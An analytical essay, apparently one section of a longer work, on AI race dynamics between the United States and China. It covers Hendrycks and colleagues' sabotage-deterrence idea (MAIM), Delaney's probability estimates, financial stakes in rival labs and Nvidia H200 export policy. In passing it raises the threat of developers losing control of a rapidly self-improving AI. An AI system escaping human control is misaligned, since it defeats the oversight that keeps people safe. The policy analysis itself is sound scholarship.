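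They describe two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon or overwhelm its army with drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader's AI might find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. By Powell's reasoning, only a strategic monopoly would remove the losses that keep one nuclear power from attacking another.

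The route to a monopoly that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of development in a year. A rival that started six months behind and kept to the old pace would be nine and a half years behind by the end of that year.

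Other states would have reason to fear such a project because the country running it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. If control were lost, shareholders in the company that built the AI could not expect dividends either.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to start quietly. Spies might steal information, and then hackers or blackmailed employees might spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Training is so unpredictable that a company could mistake the damage for bad luck. If that failed, the attacker could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Building underground might protect a data centre from missiles, but it would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be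 exposed to insiders and hackers.

They cite precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both examples also count against the prediction, because the United States attacked neither country, and the Soviet Union and China each built a large arsenal.

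MAIM complicates the case for cross-ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to be believable so that nobody tries for a monopoly, but if a 20% stake made China hesitate to attack an American project, the American government might feel freer to race.

MAIM and cross-ownership are more compatible if the shares mainly protect ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, and they suggest inspections to help. A shareholder would have its own reason to care about this distinction, since attacking every data centre would destroy the services that fund its dividends.

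### Would the threat of sabotage stop a race?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics of MAIM. Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and colleagues at RAND had argued that even a believable threat might fail to deter a state from pursuing superintelligence, because the state would lose its programme whether it gave in or was attacked, so it might as well try.

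Suppose, hypothetically, that success would be worth 100 to state B, an attempt costs 10, and rival A has an 80% chance of sabotaging it successfully. B expects to gain 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from trying and nothing from stopping, so it tries. With these values, the threat of sabotage deters B only if sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed.

Shares could lower that figure, so that a threat too weak on its own would be strong enough. If B earned 15 from a stake in A's developer, and A would freeze the stake if B raced, B would stop once sabotage was more than 75% likely to succeed. A stake can therefore support deterrence when the state tempted to race holds it but undermine it when the potential saboteur does, and with cross-ownership each country would be in both positions.

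Hendrycks and Khoja reply to RAND that the threat is useful even if B races. B would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If B refused inspections and hardened its data centres anyway, other states would learn what it intended.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM lacks two strengths of nuclear deterrence, reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it needs neither, because the attacker aims to stop the project. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On this account, MAIM has the logic of Fearon's preventive wars. It therefore shares their weakness as a source of stability, because a government may attack on a mistaken forecast.

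The critics also doubted that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This is a good reason to expect preparations for an attack but a weaker reason to expect the attack itself, since a political leader would have to order it and live with the consequences.

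Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, and questioned whether either could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Evidence that the gap is small therefore reassures people who expect steady progress, but not those who expect a recursion, because they think a lead of a few months could be enough.

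David Abecassis raised the possibility that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, A would have to attack before the recursion began, while B's project still looked commercial and A had little evidence that it needed to sacrifice its shares.

### Delaney's odds

Delaney's essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives a probability for each. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. For simplicity, the essay treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker.

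| Premise | Delaney's probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China would fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
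| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American development might continue underground or at scattered sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will prevent an American monopoly. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay, and about a 17% chance that they cause one but the United States refuses to back down. This last outcome is the most likely to lead to a major war.

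A stake would act mainly on the second premise. If it lowered that premise's probability from 60% to 40%, the chance of a damaging attack would fall from 42% to 28%. It would have little effect on the first premise, since dividends would not change the mind of a Chinese government that expected to lose nearly all its power. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. By then, the United States would presumably have frozen any Chinese shares.

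Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, fear of a decisive lead may currently be weaker in China than American writers assume. These doubts could fade as the models improve, and Delaney expects China's awareness to grow.

Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A country with a decisive advantage could almost certainly defeat any rival but might still suffer heavy losses, such as lost trade, or even destroyed cities if a few dozen enemy warheads survived. A country with an overwhelming advantage could win with negligible losses. The United States might therefore have good reasons not to use a merely decisive advantage against China. American shares in Chinese companies would add to those reasons, although a conqueror might expect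 to seize the companies entirely.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a project is at risk if any capable rival finds it intolerable. If three states each had an independent 10% chance of sabotaging it, the chance that at least one would do so is 27%. If China were one of the three, a two-country arrangement that gave it a stake would leave the other two as dangerous as before. Snidal reasoned that relative gains matter less in trade as the number of states grows. An AI project, however, becomes less safe with each additional state that can sabotage it.

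### Racing on the same assumption

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, and treat this as a reason not to race. They argue that a race makes sense for the United States only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments are rational enough to know it. But a rational Chinese government would then have reason to go to war before the United States succeeded. Rushing would also make developers more likely to lose control of the AI. Even if they kept control, whoever held that much power could threaten America's democratic institutions.

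Supporters of racing must therefore assume that China is alert enough to race but too passive to attempt sabotage. They could drop that assumption if they supposed that a lead would bring only ordinary advantages. But then there is less to gain from racing, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, and a financial stake in a rival's AI is more likely to deter sabotage.

Governments may race without resolving the contradiction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials would accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Anyone who took the slogan literally would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. This corresponds to an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and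 colleagues left out of their race model.

### What Washington and Beijing say

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. But after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel between the two governments for incidents.

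Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not show that both governments officially expect superintelligence. The White House said that both sides had agreed to this wording, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

The two leaders also differed about the danger of AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Neither position shows whether the leader thinks a lead in AI could be decisive, because someone can doubt that AI will escape human control and still believe that it will make one country dominant.

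The incident channel would be useful in the world Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where a government might mistake an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

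On trade, they agreed to more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction. Grieco would expect roughly this from two states that watch each other's gains, since the amounts are equal and anything sensitive is left out, but equal amounts are also easy to agree on.

On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule would limit how the two militaries use AI but not how powerful the AI becomes.

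Public statements are weak evidence of what governments expect. A president can talk about winning a race to please voters, and a government that expected a decisive lead might keep quiet about it. Sales of advanced chips to a rival are a better test because the government has to choose between making money and keeping the rival weak.

### A cut of the price

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, and the best come from the American company Nvidia. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August 2025 the administration announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these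 sales.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 officials reviewed each H200 export application individually, subject to security conditions. It also reports that Nvidia had to bring the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, into the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxed the chips as imports.

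The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Kessler told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

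By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that it licensed imports case by case and required the companies to keep most of the chips outside mainland China. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips. In November, Reuters reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

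| Nvidia's financial quarter | Licensed H200-type sales to China | A 25% cut would be |
|---|---|---|
| To 26 July 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion | Less than $0.23 billion |
| To 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| The following quarter (forecast) | None | None |

The July figure comes from Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, and the later figures come from Reuters. The third column assumes that the tariff applied to the full sale price.

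On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the previous week over his personal conduct, including a relationship with a businesswoman suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

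The day before Kress spoke, the US government had also issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer suggested that the training might have happened in such data centres.

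### Objections and replies

The arrangement paid the United States to strengthen its rival's AI, and its opponents objected for that reason. According to Technopolis News, China hawks were furious because they wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead. They did not complain that the 25% tariff was too low. A higher tariff would have raised more money without making each chip less useful to China.

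Congress was less willing than the administration to accept the trade, as it had been over the FSX fighter. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December by saying that profit would never come before patriotism. He added that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang, who had returned as chief executive by then, testified that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

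Huang had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Apart from Nvidia's profits, there is a relative-gains argument for selling to China. If Chinese companies rely on American chips, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the United States keeps leverage over China. Beijing seems to have reasoned the same way. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

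Hawks in Washington and officials in Beijing both opposed the sales, each fearing that the other country would gain more. Both could be right if they were considering different periods. The chips would help Chinese laboratories immediately, while the harm to Chinese chipmakers would build up over years. A government that expected decisive AI within two or three years would care mostly about the laboratories. Beijing gave more weight to the chipmakers, which suggests that it was planning for a longer contest.

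### What price for a lead?

The American licences also suggest that Washington was not convinced AI would soon be decisive. If all ten companies had allowances of 100,000, it was prepared to let Chinese buyers have about a million H200s. A government convinced that computing power would soon settle the contest permanently would hardly have agreed to that in return for a 25% tariff. On sales of $2.4 billion, the tariff would raise about $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

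We still can't infer American officials' k, the weight they put on China's lead, from the sales. Suppose the $2.4 billion of sales brought the United States $1.8 billion in profits and tariffs. Under Grieco's formula, an official with a k of 1 would approve them if China gained less than $3.6 billion. With a k of 4, the limit would be $2.25 billion. An official who cared a great deal about China's lead could therefore still approve the sales if they thought the chips were worth little to China.

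The administration allowed sales of the older H200 chip to China but not of Blackwell chips, at any tariff. American negotiators had similarly withheld the source code for the flight-control computer in the FSX deal. In both cases, the United States was willing to sell useful technology but not the most sensitive part. A proposal that offered China only dividends would be consistent with this approach, while a joint laboratory with equal access to the best model would go far beyond what it allows.

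Refusing to sell also cost the United States less than estimates of Nvidia's lost sales suggest. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But Kress said that orders already waiting for newer chips would keep overall revenue from suffering, and Huang had said in August that Nvidia would grow much faster if it could make more chips. A company that can sell everything it makes loses little when its government bans sales to one group of customers. The ban is therefore weak evidence that Washington would give up tens of billions of dollars to protect its lead.

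China probably gave up more by refusing American chips. Its companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips, and the alternatives were worse. The government still held back most of the chips to reduce its dependence on the United States. It could object to shares in American AI developers for the same reason, since Washington could freeze the dividends as easily as it could cut off the chips.

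The arrangement was also a less direct test of deterrence than a stake would be. The United States collected its tariff when the chips entered the country, whether or not a Chinese laboratory later succeeded with them. If American hackers had then destroyed the laboratory's data centre, the Treasury would have kept the money, and Nvidia might have sold replacement chips. A shareholder would have more reason for restraint because it would lose future dividends.

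However, those dividends would have to survive changes of policy. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, asked for 15%, allowed the better H200 for 25%, and then tightened the rules on foreign data centres. Nvidia stopped shipments under the 25% arrangement after only a few months. A government deciding whether to spare a rival's project would have to guess how many such reversals would come before its stake paid most of its return.
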